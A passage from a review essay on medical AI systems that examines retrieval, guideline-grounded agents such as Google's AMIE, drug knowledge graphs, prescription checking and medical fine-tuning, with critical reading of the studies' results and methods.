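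Strong models most likely gain so little because they already have the knowledge in textbooks and journal articles, so the passages add few facts and some distractions. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), which tested five models with downloadable weights, also found that the gains from medical retrieval were small and inconsistent. But these tests mostly cover established medicine and seldom require knowledge of a guideline that changed last month or one hospital's protocol, which even the best model may lack. Kim and colleagues make this point too and don't conclude that retrieval is useless for strong models.

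### Retrieval from a single guideline

Retrieval worked much better when the collection was small and certain to contain the answer. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions based on a single document, the 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer. The models answered with and without the five best-matching passages. The search found the right material about 92% of the time.

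The share of answers containing a false or invented claim fell from 42% without the guideline to 4% with it. For GPT-5, the share fell from 28% to 4%. Overall accuracy clearly improved only for the three weaker models.

A Claude model produced these figures by comparing each answer with one taken from the guideline, without being told whether the answer had come from retrieval. Three specialists also graded the answers, but they could tell which ones had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, so the researchers gave their scores less weight. The test suits retrieval well, because the guideline contained the answer to every question and defined what was correct. But a doctor who needs a national recommendation is in much the same position. Models that get Norway's antibiotic doses wrong might do far better if they could search the Norwegian guideline.

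### Why commercial tools can still do well

The Yale results seem to conflict with NOHARM, where clinical tools led, and with a large comparison in which physicians preferred one of these tools. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The main set was 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, with the rest tied. OpenEvidence also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

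OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. The questions may also have favoured the tool, since they were ones doctors had chosen to ask it. It still led, by a smaller margin, on questions from OpenAI's HealthBench and among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account.

All three general models could search the web in this test, so it compared one kind of retrieval with another, whereas the Yale team compared retrieval with none. A company may also search better texts than the Yale system did, rank them better, use a stronger model or give it better instructions, and outsiders can't tell which of these matters most. Feng and colleagues could not give a version number for the OpenEvidence system they tested.

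Some of the differences are public. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a review by a librarian and a library assistant in Toronto, lists OpenEvidence's licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA journals and Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. The company has confirmed that it trained its model on the full text of the *New England Journal*, but it is unclear whether it also trained on the full text of the other two sources. The reviewers also found that answers are often written for American doctors, so Canadians have to state where they are. When they asked for the same in-depth report on cervical screening twice, a month apart, the number of references rose from 13 to 23.

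OpenEvidence's references do at least appear to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 of them and confirmed none as invented. They did not check whether the references supported the claims, a test the models in the Yale study often failed.

In *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, two medical retrieval systems had no significant advantage over ChatGPT. Which type of system works better may depend on the question. The physician Adam Rodman told Spichak, "For a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose, I'll use OpenEvidence", but he uses a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

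### Drug facts for pharmacy questions

*DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval helped with looking up drugs, a narrower task than searching all of medicine. The study tested ten models on 141 multiple-choice questions from a website that prepares students for the American pharmacists' licensing exam. Without retrieval, the models scored between 46% and 92%. Some of the weaker models' errors came from gaps in knowledge, such as confusing Tavist with Tavist ND, two allergy medicines with different active ingredients. The NHS model made the same kind of error in its wrong guesses about Monomil XL.

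DrugRAG first uses OpenAI's o3 to pick out three to six key terms from the question. It sends these to a service called Medical Chat, which returns up to 200 words of drug information under headings such as use, dose limits, interactions and reasons to avoid the drug. DrugRAG then gives this summary to the model being tested, which answers the question. The researchers tried the method on five of the lower-scoring models.

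| Model | Alone | With DrugRAG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% |

The gains for the two Gemini models could be due to chance. When given the drug facts, Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected 35 answers but got 25 others wrong that it had previously got right. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

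The short, structured summaries probably helped, as drug facts in the prompt raised accuracy in DoseBench. But the weaker models also had help from stronger ones. o3 scored 89% on these questions by itself, so its choice of terms may have pointed towards the answer, and Medical Chat uses a language model to write its summaries. The researchers didn't test DrugRAG on the strongest models. GPT-5 scored 92% without it, more than any model scored with it, so a developer who could choose the model would have gained more by switching to GPT-5.

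### Wound care with the right handout

When a document is short enough, developers can skip the search and give the model all of it, as Google's AMIE system does with whole guidelines. Any remaining errors then can't come from the search. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, using questions from people learning to look after a wound.

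The participants were 73 skin cancer patients who had just had surgery. While they waited for a surgeon to close the real wound, they practised a 14-step dressing procedure on a mock one. They could ask questions of a voice assistant that a researcher was secretly operating. They asked 171, of which 160 needed a reply. For 67 of these (42%), knowing the procedure was not enough, because the answer depended on what the patient was holding, had already done or could see. For example, one patient asked, "Is this the tape?"

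The researchers later gave the same questions to seven models, along with the conversation so far. On average, the models made an error in 68% of their replies. This fell to 63% when they were given the full procedure, and to 55% when they were also given a four-page aftercare handout. Even with both documents, the best model made an error on 39% of the questions. GPT-4o graded the replies, and its judgments of whether a reply contained an error largely matched those of two human reviewers.

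Incorrect medical or practical guidance was still the most common error for six of the seven models. The study doesn't separate mistakes about facts in the handout from mistakes about facts the handout omitted, so some may come from missing knowledge and others from misapplied knowledge. About a third of the errors concerned the patient's situation. In these, a model confirmed something it couldn't see or moved on before the patient had finished the current step.

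The written procedure made the second of these errors, introducing a later step too early, more common. After the researchers added the procedure, the error appeared in 35 replies that hadn't contained it before and disappeared from only seven. When one patient was washing their hands and asked, "Do I do it?", GPT-4o originally replied that they should wash them thoroughly. With the procedure available, it added that the patient could then put the supplies on the counter. The document listed the next steps but didn't include how far the patient had got. Similarly, giving models drug facts in DoseBench could lead them to overlook missing information.

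These seven models are now old, so Bali and colleagues repeated the test with six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They also told the models not to assume anything the models couldn't see and not to move on early. This helped, but the average error rate across all levels of context was still 47.5%, and the lowest for any model was 28.1%. When a patient asked, "This is Vaseline, right?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that it appeared to be, although it had no camera.

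The experts who wrote the reference answers couldn't see the patient either. They replied that the Vaseline comes in a labelled packet, so the patient could check. When a patient asked whether a dressing was the right size, the experts explained that it should cover the wound completely.

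## Guidelines and drug formularies in the system: Google's AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system from Google that interviews patients by text chat and plans their care. It gives its model whole guidelines, typically 30 to 50 pages long, whereas the Yale system gave its model short passages found by a search. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) describes a version of AMIE that follows patients over several visits. The guidelines should reduce errors caused by missing knowledge, and the interview should reduce those caused by missing patient information.

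### One agent talks, another plans

A patient in a chat expects a reply within seconds, but a model needs longer to work through hundreds of pages. Google therefore divided the work between two agents, both built on its Gemini models. The dialogue agent talks to the patient. Before each reply, it decides what to do next, writes a draft and revises it. It also keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan from one visit to the next.

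The planning agent works in the background, in four steps:

1. It writes up to five search queries and compares them with summaries of 627 documents. Of these, 527 come from NICE and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a British reference work for clinicians.
2. It loads the best matches in full, about six documents on average.
3. Meanwhile, it writes four draft plans from the patient's details alone.
4. With the documents in view, it merges the drafts into one plan and adds citations.

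The software forces the model to write an analysis of the patient first, then the goals of treatment, then the steps with their citations. It also restricts what the model can enter as a citation. This should prevent invented references like those in the Yale study, though the model may still cite a real guideline that doesn't support its advice.

A full round of planning takes about 80 seconds, so the plan can lag a few messages behind the conversation. The agent writes a final version after the conversation ends, when it has all the patient's answers.

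### From Gurmeet's headaches to a plan

The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* includes a plan for Gurmeet, a fictional man from one of the 20 cases the researchers used to develop the system. His headaches, sweating and high blood pressure together suggest phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases adrenaline and similar hormones.

The plan has 14 items in three groups, the first of which is for the conversation. AMIE should ask when the headaches began, where they are and what sets them off. It should also ask about stomach pain, paleness, anxiety, changes in vision and low blood pressure on standing, all of which can occur with this tumour. It should go through his medicines, including any bought without a prescription, and get readings such as blood pressure in both arms.

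The dialogue agent can then ask the patient these questions. The question about other signs of the tumour cites the BMJ document on phaeochromocytoma, so the guideline influences the interview as well as the treatment. In DoseBench and the wound-care study, extra text sometimes led models to overlook missing information about the person. AMIE's design at least lets the model use a guideline to find out more.

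The second group contains tests, including a heart tracing, blood and urine tests for the tumour's hormones, and a scan of the abdomen if those tests suggest a tumour. The third group covers treatment and follow-up: changes to diet and exercise, a painkiller such as paracetamol, another appointment in one to two weeks, advice on when to get urgent help, and referral to specialists if the tests confirm the tumour.

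Ten of the 14 items cite a guideline. The painkiller is one of the four that don't, and the plan gives no dose for it. One of *Nature*'s reviewers compared the plan with BMJ's guidance and found that it didn't mention genetic testing after a confirmed diagnosis or address whether Gurmeet was in a hypertensive crisis, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The researchers accepted the first point. They replied that measuring his blood pressure partly covered the second, but conceded that AMIE could have considered a crisis explicitly. The plan cites the BMJ document on this tumour three times in its advice on tests and referral, so the model evidently had access to it and still left these things out.

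### Three visits with an actor

The trial compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India on 100 fictional cases, which ranged from sinusitis and bladder infection to heart failure and Parkinson's disease. Half the cases had an added difficulty, such as a patient who gave inconsistent information or had several illnesses.

Trained actors played the patients by text chat. Each case had three visits, and the later ones introduced new symptoms, test results or reactions to treatment. The visits were about two days apart, even when weeks were supposed to have passed. The same actor went through each case twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without being told which was which.

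After every visit, AMIE and the doctor each wrote the likely diagnoses, the guidelines that applied and a plan. The doctors could consult the same 627 documents as AMIE, with no time limit once the chat was over, and could reread earlier conversations. Three specialists rated each case without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written the answers, and the researchers used the median of the three ratings. The table shows how often the ratings were favourable, with AMIE first and the doctors second.

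| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole plan appropriate | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Treatments agree with guidelines | 91% / 78% | 93% / 75% | 97% / 79% |
| No significant error | 96% / 90% | 96% / 91% | 98% / 89% |
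| No inappropriate tests | 91% / 82% | 91% / 86% | 88% / 90% |

The specialists rated 15 aspects of the plans at each of the three visits, for a total of 45 comparisons. AMIE was significantly better in 26 of them, and the doctors were significantly better in none. Every difference in the first four rows of the table is significant, but in the last two rows, only the difference in errors at the third visit is significant.

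(The *Nature* article puts the doctors' agreement with guidelines at the first visit at 87%. The case counts in the *Peer Review File*, which *Nature* published with the article, give 78%, and only that figure fits the reported significance. The article also calls a difference of 100% to 97% in follow-up advice highly significant, although the researchers had told the reviewers that this came from a software error and that the corrected result was not significant.)

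AMIE's largest lead over the doctors was in how precisely it described treatment. According to Liévin and colleagues, an earlier version might have suggested "prescribe an antibiotic", while this one names the drug, dose, route and duration. That is an improvement, but the doctors had to type their plans by hand. In a clinic, the ordering software often fills in a standard dose, so some of their vagueness would probably disappear.

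The specialists also found the doctors' treatments less appropriate, by 21 to 28 percentage points, which vagueness doesn't explain. But about nine in ten of the doctors' plans contained no significant error, so many of the plans the specialists marked down were probably incomplete or second-best rather than dangerous.

The size of AMIE's lead depends somewhat on who did the rating. An earlier version of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) reported ratings from one specialist per case, and AMIE's plan as a whole was significantly better only at the first visit, by 88% to 74%. With three specialists per case, the lead was larger and appeared at all three visits. The specialists may also have guessed which plans came from AMIE, since removing the names doesn't hide a longer or more detailed style.

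### What the reviewers objected to

The doctors worked in Canada and India, but the guidelines were British. A reviewer asked whether this was fair and whether the doctors would have done better if judged by their own countries' guidelines. The researchers replied that other countries use or adapt the British guidelines and that the doctors could read them for as long as they liked. They conceded that the doctors may not have known the British guidelines well, and added this to the paper.

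The objection is strong for the row on agreement with guidelines. A doctor in India who prescribes as Indian colleagues do could lose marks there without making a medical mistake. It is weaker for the rows on appropriate plans and treatments, because the specialists who judged these also came from India and North America. The doctors picked suitable guidelines about as often as AMIE did, but their treatments matched those guidelines less often, perhaps because few people will read 50 pages of guidance after a consultation.

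Another reviewer, a physician, doubted that the doctors in the trial were typical. In a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the doctor had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions, which also concerned other physicians the reviewer consulted. The researchers replied that doctors vary in real life too, and that they had chosen the case to show weaknesses as well as strengths. They later released AMIE's answers for all the cases but the doctors' answers for only two, in *Detailed view of two sample scenarios*, so outsiders can't check whether the arthritis consultation was an exception.

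The same reviewer tried AMIE and found that it was slow and asked so many questions that it resembled a medical student more than a physician. The researchers blamed the delays on shared servers. They accepted that AMIE's interviews can differ from an experienced doctor's, but pointed out that both the actors and the specialists had preferred its conversations.

The reviewer's most persistent concern was mistakes in AMIE's hidden reasoning. In a case of depression, AMIE had reasoned that the patient should learn the warning signs of a heart attack and a stroke, which had nothing to do with the treatment, though the final plan left this out. The reviewer asked how often such mistakes occur and how often they lead to a wrong answer. The researchers said that finding out would require clinicians to read more than 1,200 long pieces of reasoning, and left it to future work. The reviewer replied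 that even if faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer in one case, it will sometimes lead to a wrong one. That is a fair point, although the specialists' ratings show that AMIE's final plans seldom contained a significant error.

### Did AMIE need its special design?

The trial can't show how much the guidelines helped, because AMIE always had them. A third reviewer asked how much of AMIE's performance came from its design and how much from the underlying model. In response, the researchers reran the trial with programs as the patients and the grader, and compared AMIE with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model it was built on, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

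| | Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | AMIE as in the trial | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked properly about family history | 64% | 90% | 95% |
| Asked properly about medicines | 91% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Plan appropriate | 78% | 72% | 95% |

Google's additions improved the older model's interviewing but slightly lowered the scores of its plans. With only a simple instruction, the newer model did better than AMIE on all three measures, and adding AMIE's two-agent design to it changed little.

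These percentages are less reliable than the specialists' ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash both simulated the patients and graded the results, so its grades may be biased towards its own answers. It rated only 72% of AMIE's plans appropriate, whereas the specialists had approved at least 95%. The grading also left out agreement with guidelines, where the planning agent should help most. In a separate test on the 20 development cases, plans improved when the agent could retrieve guidelines, but a Gemini model also graded those plans.

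Liévin and colleagues accept that newer models may make parts of the design unnecessary. They think the lasting contribution is the method of testing a system over several visits.

### RxQA: the same questions with and without the drug text

A second test, RxQA, does compare answers with and without a reference. It has 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, half based on American drug labels and half on the British National Formulary. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the questions from these texts. Pharmacists then revised the questions, chose the right answers without seeing the model's, and rated their difficulty.

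Three primary care doctors in each country answered the questions from memory and then again with the relevant drug text. AMIE also answered with and without the reference, but had to find the right text itself. Guessing would score 25%.

| | Without the reference | With the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMIE, 282 easier questions | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Doctors, 282 easier questions | 46.6% | 67.4% |
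| AMIE, 318 harder questions | 50.6% | 57.9% |
| Doctors, 318 harder questions | 41.5% | 47.8% |

AMIE's lead over the doctors is statistically significant on the harder questions but could be due to chance on the easier ones. Across all 600 questions, the reference raised AMIE's score by about 14 percentage points and the doctors' by about 13.

How Google chose the questions affects both comparisons. It kept only those that Gemini 1.5 Flash answered correctly with the drug text but not without it. AMIE uses the same model, so excluding questions the model could already answer without the text lowers AMIE's score without the reference. Its lead over the doctors from memory would probably have been larger on a random set of questions. The selection raises AMIE's score with the reference, because Google also removed questions that the model got wrong even with the text. Nobody selected questions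 by what the doctors could answer. The pharmacists' revisions will have weakened both effects, and may partly explain why AMIE got half of the questions right from memory when its model had originally failed them.

The 14-point gain is a poor guide to how much a formulary would help with everyday questions, because Google picked the questions for which the drug text made a difference. The doctors' gain is better evidence that looking things up helps, although facts too obscure for the model are probably obscure to doctors too.

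Newer models gained much less. On the American half of the test, GPT-5 scored 71.7% without the label and 76.3% with it. OpenAI's o3 went from 70.1% to 76.5%, and a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 74.0% to 76.3%. These small gains fit the finding at Yale that strong models gain little from retrieved text. The results also give little sign that questions written by Gemini favoured Google's system, as a reviewer had worried they would.

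Even when the researchers gave GPT-5 and o3 the right label, both models still got nearly a quarter of the questions wrong. The label contained the facts they needed, so a failed search can't explain these errors. The models may have misapplied the facts, for example by missing an exception. But three different systems all scored about 76%, so some of the questions may also be ambiguous or have a doubtful official answer.

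### A hundred patients in Boston

Google has also tried a version of AMIE, built on the newer Gemini 2.5, with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Adults with an upcoming appointment for an urgent problem could chat with it up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and told patients what the problem might be, so that they could discuss it at the appointment. Their doctors received the conversation and a summary. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 then saw a doctor.

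A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if it met set criteria for danger. The physician never had to stop one, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 3%. Patients were highly satisfied and trusted AI more afterwards, and the doctors found the material useful for preparing.

Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's record. AMIE had included it in its list of possibilities in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. The doctors who made the final diagnoses could read AMIE's conversation first, so its suggestions may have influenced some of those diagnoses.

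In the same study, evaluators who didn't know the source of each treatment plan rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans as similar in overall quality, with no significant difference in appropriateness or safety. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective, which fits the Stanford study, where the AI systems' plans cost more.

In the Boston study, AMIE did not have the large lead over doctors that it had in the trial with actors. The Boston doctors saw their patients in person at their own clinic, while the doctors in the trial had to use text chat and British guidelines. This supports the suspicion that the trial's format hurt the doctors' performance, although the Boston study was small and used a different version of AMIE.

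Neither the patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's treatment plans, so nobody took a drug or had a test because AMIE had recommended it. Evaluators judged the plans on paper. The live supervision therefore checked whether AMIE could safely interview patients and discuss possible diagnoses with them, but not whether its treatment advice was safe to follow.

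## Drug graphs, rule checks and further training

AMIE's model receives whole guidelines and has to find and apply the right lines itself. Developers can reduce this work by storing drug facts as separate entries that ordinary software looks up. They can also train the model further on real prescribing decisions.

### From a conversation to a graph

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GAP*, set out to correct two faults. Models overlook details that a patient mentioned earlier in a conversation, and they lack drug facts that few texts contain. GAP uses knowledge graphs in four steps:

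1. A language model picks out the diseases, symptoms and drugs in the patient's messages. It records the status of each, such as whether a drug the patient took has worked, and notes age, sex, blood pressure and pregnancy if they come up.
2. The software arranges these facts in a graph around the patient. It then matches the names to entries in Chinese medical knowledge graphs, which link diseases to treatments and drugs to the conditions that rule them out.
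3. It turns the links into short texts. Some list possible treatments for the patient's symptom. Others come from paths through the graph that medical professionals defined in advance, which find or exclude drugs for someone with the patient's conditions. The system can also put these paths as questions to a model or a web search.
4. The model receives the conversation, the patient's graph and the short texts, and recommends a drug.

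In one test conversation, a pregnant woman wanted relief from itching. Without the graph, the model recommended loratadine, an antihistamine. Zhong and colleagues count this as an error because pregnant women should use loratadine with caution. With GAP's texts, the model chose the drug in the reference answer.

British advice is different. SPS's *Hayfever or allergic rhinitis treatment during pregnancy*, written for NHS professionals, names loratadine and cetirizine as the preferred antihistamines in pregnancy. The NHS's *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking loratadine* tells patients, "You can take loratadine in pregnancy." A graph that warned against loratadine would therefore steer pregnant women in Britain away from a suitable drug. A knowledge graph contains its sources' judgements, which vary between countries as guidelines do.

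The main test used DialMed, a set of conversations about breathing, digestive and skin problems from a Chinese online consultation service. The models chose drugs from a list, and their choices were scored against the drugs in the reference answers using F1, the same combination of precision and recall that NOHARM uses.

| Method | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Model asked directly | 19.7% |
| Model given worked examples and told to reason | 36.2% |
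| GAP with the patient's graph only | 36.2% |
| Simpler retrieval from a knowledge graph | 42.4% |
| Full GAP | 54.3% |
| DDN, a smaller system trained on such conversations | 59.8% |

The patient's graph added nothing by itself, so the gain came from the medical facts. This is surprising, because when three experts examined 30 bad answers from the model without GAP, they attributed most of them to overlooked details and only 30% to missing drug knowledge. Perhaps a reminder of a detail such as pregnancy helps only when the drug's restrictions appear next to it. Some of the "errors" may also have been acceptable drugs that the doctor did not choose.

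The paper's main text gives the model as DeepSeek-V3, but its appendix gives it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both are old, and a current model would probably have fewer gaps for the graph to fill.

### Checking a prescription against stored rules

GAP leaves the final choice of drug to the model. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks prescriptions a doctor has already written. Language models first extract facts from drug documents. The system stores numerical limits, such as the dose for a given age and kidney function, in database tables, and stores ingredients, drug families and interactions in a graph. It keeps each fact with the sentence it came from.

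To check a prescription, a model first lists what needs checking for the patient. A fixed program then writes the database queries, so the model can't invent an entry. For doses, another fixed procedure looks for a rule that matches the patient exactly and uses a broader one if none does. A model then compares the retrieved facts with the prescription and writes a report that links each finding to its source sentence. If a rule depends on kidney function and the record contains no kidney test, the report should list the missing test as an information gap.

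This design suits the woman in Copenhagen whose throat swells when she takes penicillin. If her record includes the allergy, a graph query links pivmecillinam to the penicillin family, so the model doesn't have to recognise the drug as a penicillin from a name that doesn't make this obvious.

The researchers tested the system on the records and prescriptions of 100 hospital patients, with five checks for each. They compared it with a senior pharmacist working from memory and with the hospital's own rule system, which staff had written by hand and maintained for over 20 years. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

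| | Problems found, of 37 | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Hospital's rule system | 25 | 23 |
| New system | 26 | 9 |

The new system found only one more problem than the old rules did, but it raised far fewer false alarms, which matters because pharmacists who see too many false alarms tend to ignore real ones. The old rules also missed every problem that arose from the patient's age, kidney function or similar circumstances. Unlike fixed rules, a language model can read the notes and laboratory reports that often contain these facts.

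The comparison is biased towards the new system, because the same pharmacist compiled the list of 37 problems by reviewing the cases again with the help of the system's own knowledge base. The list could easily omit problems that the knowledge base didn't cover. The pharmacist raised no false alarms, but this is less impressive because the same person decided what counted as a problem.

A second test used more than 1,000 artificial prescriptions, each of which broke a rule in a drug's package insert. The system's F1 score was 0.86, compared with 0.66 when the model read the whole insert and 0.45 when it had no reference text. Selecting the relevant facts therefore helped a great deal, as it did when the Yale researchers filtered out irrelevant passages. However, the test was ideal for a system that looks up facts from package inserts, because the prescriptions were made from those inserts.

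### What a fixed rule guarantees

A database always returns the same dose limit for the same query, and a pharmacist can see where the limit came from. But the stored limit may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues compared the facts that three models extracted from 100 documents with a pharmacist's own reading of them. The best model missed 14% of the facts, and about one in eight of those it extracted was wrong.

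Written rules also leave out ordinary hospital practice. More than half of the system's warnings that a drug didn't suit the diagnosis were false. Many concerned saline, which hospitals use to dissolve drugs and flush tubes, though package inserts don't list these as medical uses. The model that reviewed NHS records made a similar mistake when it treated two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate.

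Software can give a stricter kind of guarantee if it chooses the final set of drugs. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) takes scores for 151 types of drug from a model trained on hospital records. For each patient, a program then finds the set of K drugs that has the highest total score while containing at most B pairs listed as interacting, so the set stays within that limit whatever the scores are.

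The program considers the whole set of drugs at once because replacing them one at a time can miss the highest-scoring combination. Suppose a patient should get two drugs that don't interact. Drug A scores 9, B scores 8, C scores 7 and D scores 1, and A interacts with both B and C. A simple repair starts with A and B, removes B because its score is lower, rejects C because it also interacts with A, and ends with A and D for a total of 10. The program picks B and C for a total of 15.

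Agarwal and colleagues measured how well the chosen drug sets matched doctors' prescriptions by dividing the number of drugs in both sets by the number in either. Under the strictest of three limits, the program scored 0.403 and the simple repair scored 0.379. The program's score was 0.018 lower under the strictest limit than under the loosest.

Even the strictest limit allowed about 8% of drug pairs to interact. The sets averaged 27 drugs, or 351 pairs, so a typical patient could still have about 28 listed interactions. The list doesn't distinguish severe interactions from mild ones, and the rule ignores dose, allergies and kidney function. The rule guarantees only that the number of listed interactions stays below a limit, and Agarwal and colleagues warn against treating that as clinical safety.

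### Eighty-six drugs for one patient

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples, as the Note2Chat researchers did with interviews. Zhao, Fan and colleagues used it to stop models from recommending too many drugs in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges* (2025). They worked with intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, where doctors had prescribed an average of 23 types of drug per stay. The models answered yes or no to each of 151 types, one at a time. GPT-4 recommended 86 on average, and Llama 3 recommended almost all of them.

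The wording of the question probably caused part of the excess. The models had to judge whether a drug was "effective and safe" for the patient, and many drugs are safe for patients who don't need them. Because the models judged each drug separately, they also couldn't consider the drugs they had already chosen. But the wording can't explain all of the excess, since one medical model, PMC-LLaMA, was told to approve only necessary drugs and still chose 83.

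Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4. When the researchers gave it a drug and a disease, it correctly identified whether the drug was a treatment or one to avoid 91% of the time. Llama 2 was right 54.5% of the time, little better than guessing.

The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Llama 2 on the same kind of yes-or-no question and called the result LAMO. Each training example contained the patient's diagnoses, procedures and notes, along with one candidate drug. The correct answer was "yes" if the doctors had prescribed that drug and "no" if they hadn't. Since doctors don't prescribe most drugs to any one patient, far more of the correct answers were "no" than "yes". To save computing, the researchers kept the original parameters fixed and trained small sets of additional ones.

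| | Types of drug per patient | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 85.8 | 23% | 82% | 0.35 |
| RAREMed, the best earlier system | 23.5 | 58% | 61% | 0.58 |
| LAMO | 23.7 | 64% | 65% | 0.63 |

LAMO recommended almost the same number of drugs as the doctors, and nearly two thirds of its choices matched theirs. But it missed more of the drugs they prescribed than GPT-4 did, so the training reduced errors of commission and increased errors of omission. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might overprescribe much less if asked what the patient needs.

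Training on past prescriptions teaches a model to copy doctors, including their habits and mistakes. Every system was less accurate when the researchers tested it on data from later years and other hospitals, although LAMO stayed ahead of the others they compared. Removing the allergy list from LAMO's input barely changed its score. The researchers attributed this to the many blank allergy lists, but a rare allergy mistake, however dangerous, would also have little effect on a score based on matching prescriptions. As Chen and colleagues point out, the drug categories in such tests group heparin with enoxaparin and omit the dose and route, so LAMO can't correct a wrong dose.

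### Does medical training make answers safer?

Fine-tuning on broad medical material has usually helped less than LAMO's training on one narrow task. In RxEval, Chen and colleagues' test on hospital prescriptions, three medical models beat their general counterparts by only 1.2 to 2.2 points of F1, and MedGemma's advantage over Gemma on the NHS records was also small. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found a larger gain of 6.8 points for a very small MedGemma, and no significant improvement from retrieval. But in *MedMeta* (2026), which had models draw conclusions from medical studies, MedGemma's advantage largely disappeared once both models received the source material.

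Doshi (2026) examined safety rather than accuracy in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*. Three small medical models and three small general ones answered 200 real questions from patients. Three other models graded the answers for six kinds of statement that could harm someone who acted on them: treatment instructions, warnings against combining drugs, doses, advice on urgency, advice involving high-risk drugs such as insulin, and overconfident claims. They scored the severity of each kind from 0 to 5, and the highest score determined the answer's overall risk.

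| General and medical model | Overall risk, general | Overall risk, medical | Lower in the medical model | Higher in the medical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B and BioMistral-7B | 1.43 | 1.41 | High-risk drugs, urgency | Overconfidence |
| Phi-3.5-mini and OpenBioLLM-8B | 1.24 | 1.33 | Doses, high-risk drugs | Overconfidence |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Med42-8B | 1.28 | 1.25 | Doses | No clear increase |

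When a patient asked how to come off Prozac, Llama gave a schedule for reducing the dose. Med42 gave no schedule, but advised the patient to consult a healthcare provider and warned about withdrawal symptoms. Another patient asked whether a gel they had used for a vaginal infection should have worked by now. BioMistral said twice that the gel isn't recommended for genital warts, which the patient hadn't mentioned.

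Developers trained BioMistral and OpenBioLLM on large amounts of medical text, and Med42 on clinical instructions and answers. Doshi suspects that models pick up a confident style from training on medical articles. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) supports this, since it found that such training changes a model's style quickly but adds factual knowledge more slowly. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a medical version of Llama was more overconfident than the general version and worse at interpreting medical jargon. The evidence from OpenBioLLM is weaker, because it and Phi are built on different models and medical training may not explain the difference between them.

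The overall score is a poor measure of safety because it counts useful advice as risk. When asked whether a migraine can last for days, Phi warned that one lasting more than 72 hours is an emergency. The graders gave this warning an urgency risk score of 3.7 out of 5. OpenBioLLM left the warning out and scored 0, though its answer was arguably more dangerous. The graders also didn't follow Doshi's instructions consistently, since those allow at most 3 for advice that is too urgent. An unchanged total is therefore weak evidence that medical training made the models no safer.

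The graders' results also differed on overconfidence. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement was 0.71 for the severity of doses, 0.31 for overconfidence and 0.19 for high-risk drugs. GPT-4o-mini's grades showed no increase in overconfidence in BioMistral, and Claude Haiku 3.5's showed no clear increase in OpenBioLLM. Clinicians had not yet finished checking the grades.

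### Updating, tracing and missing facts

Official advice can change, as it did when Norway shortened the course of treatment for cystitis in pregnant women. In a database like the one Zhu and colleagues built, someone can update the number of days once, and the next check will use it. Updating GAP's graph would also give its model the new duration, although the model might still repeat the old one from its training. A model fine-tuned to recommend durations would need new examples, and for some time most hospital records would still show the old course.

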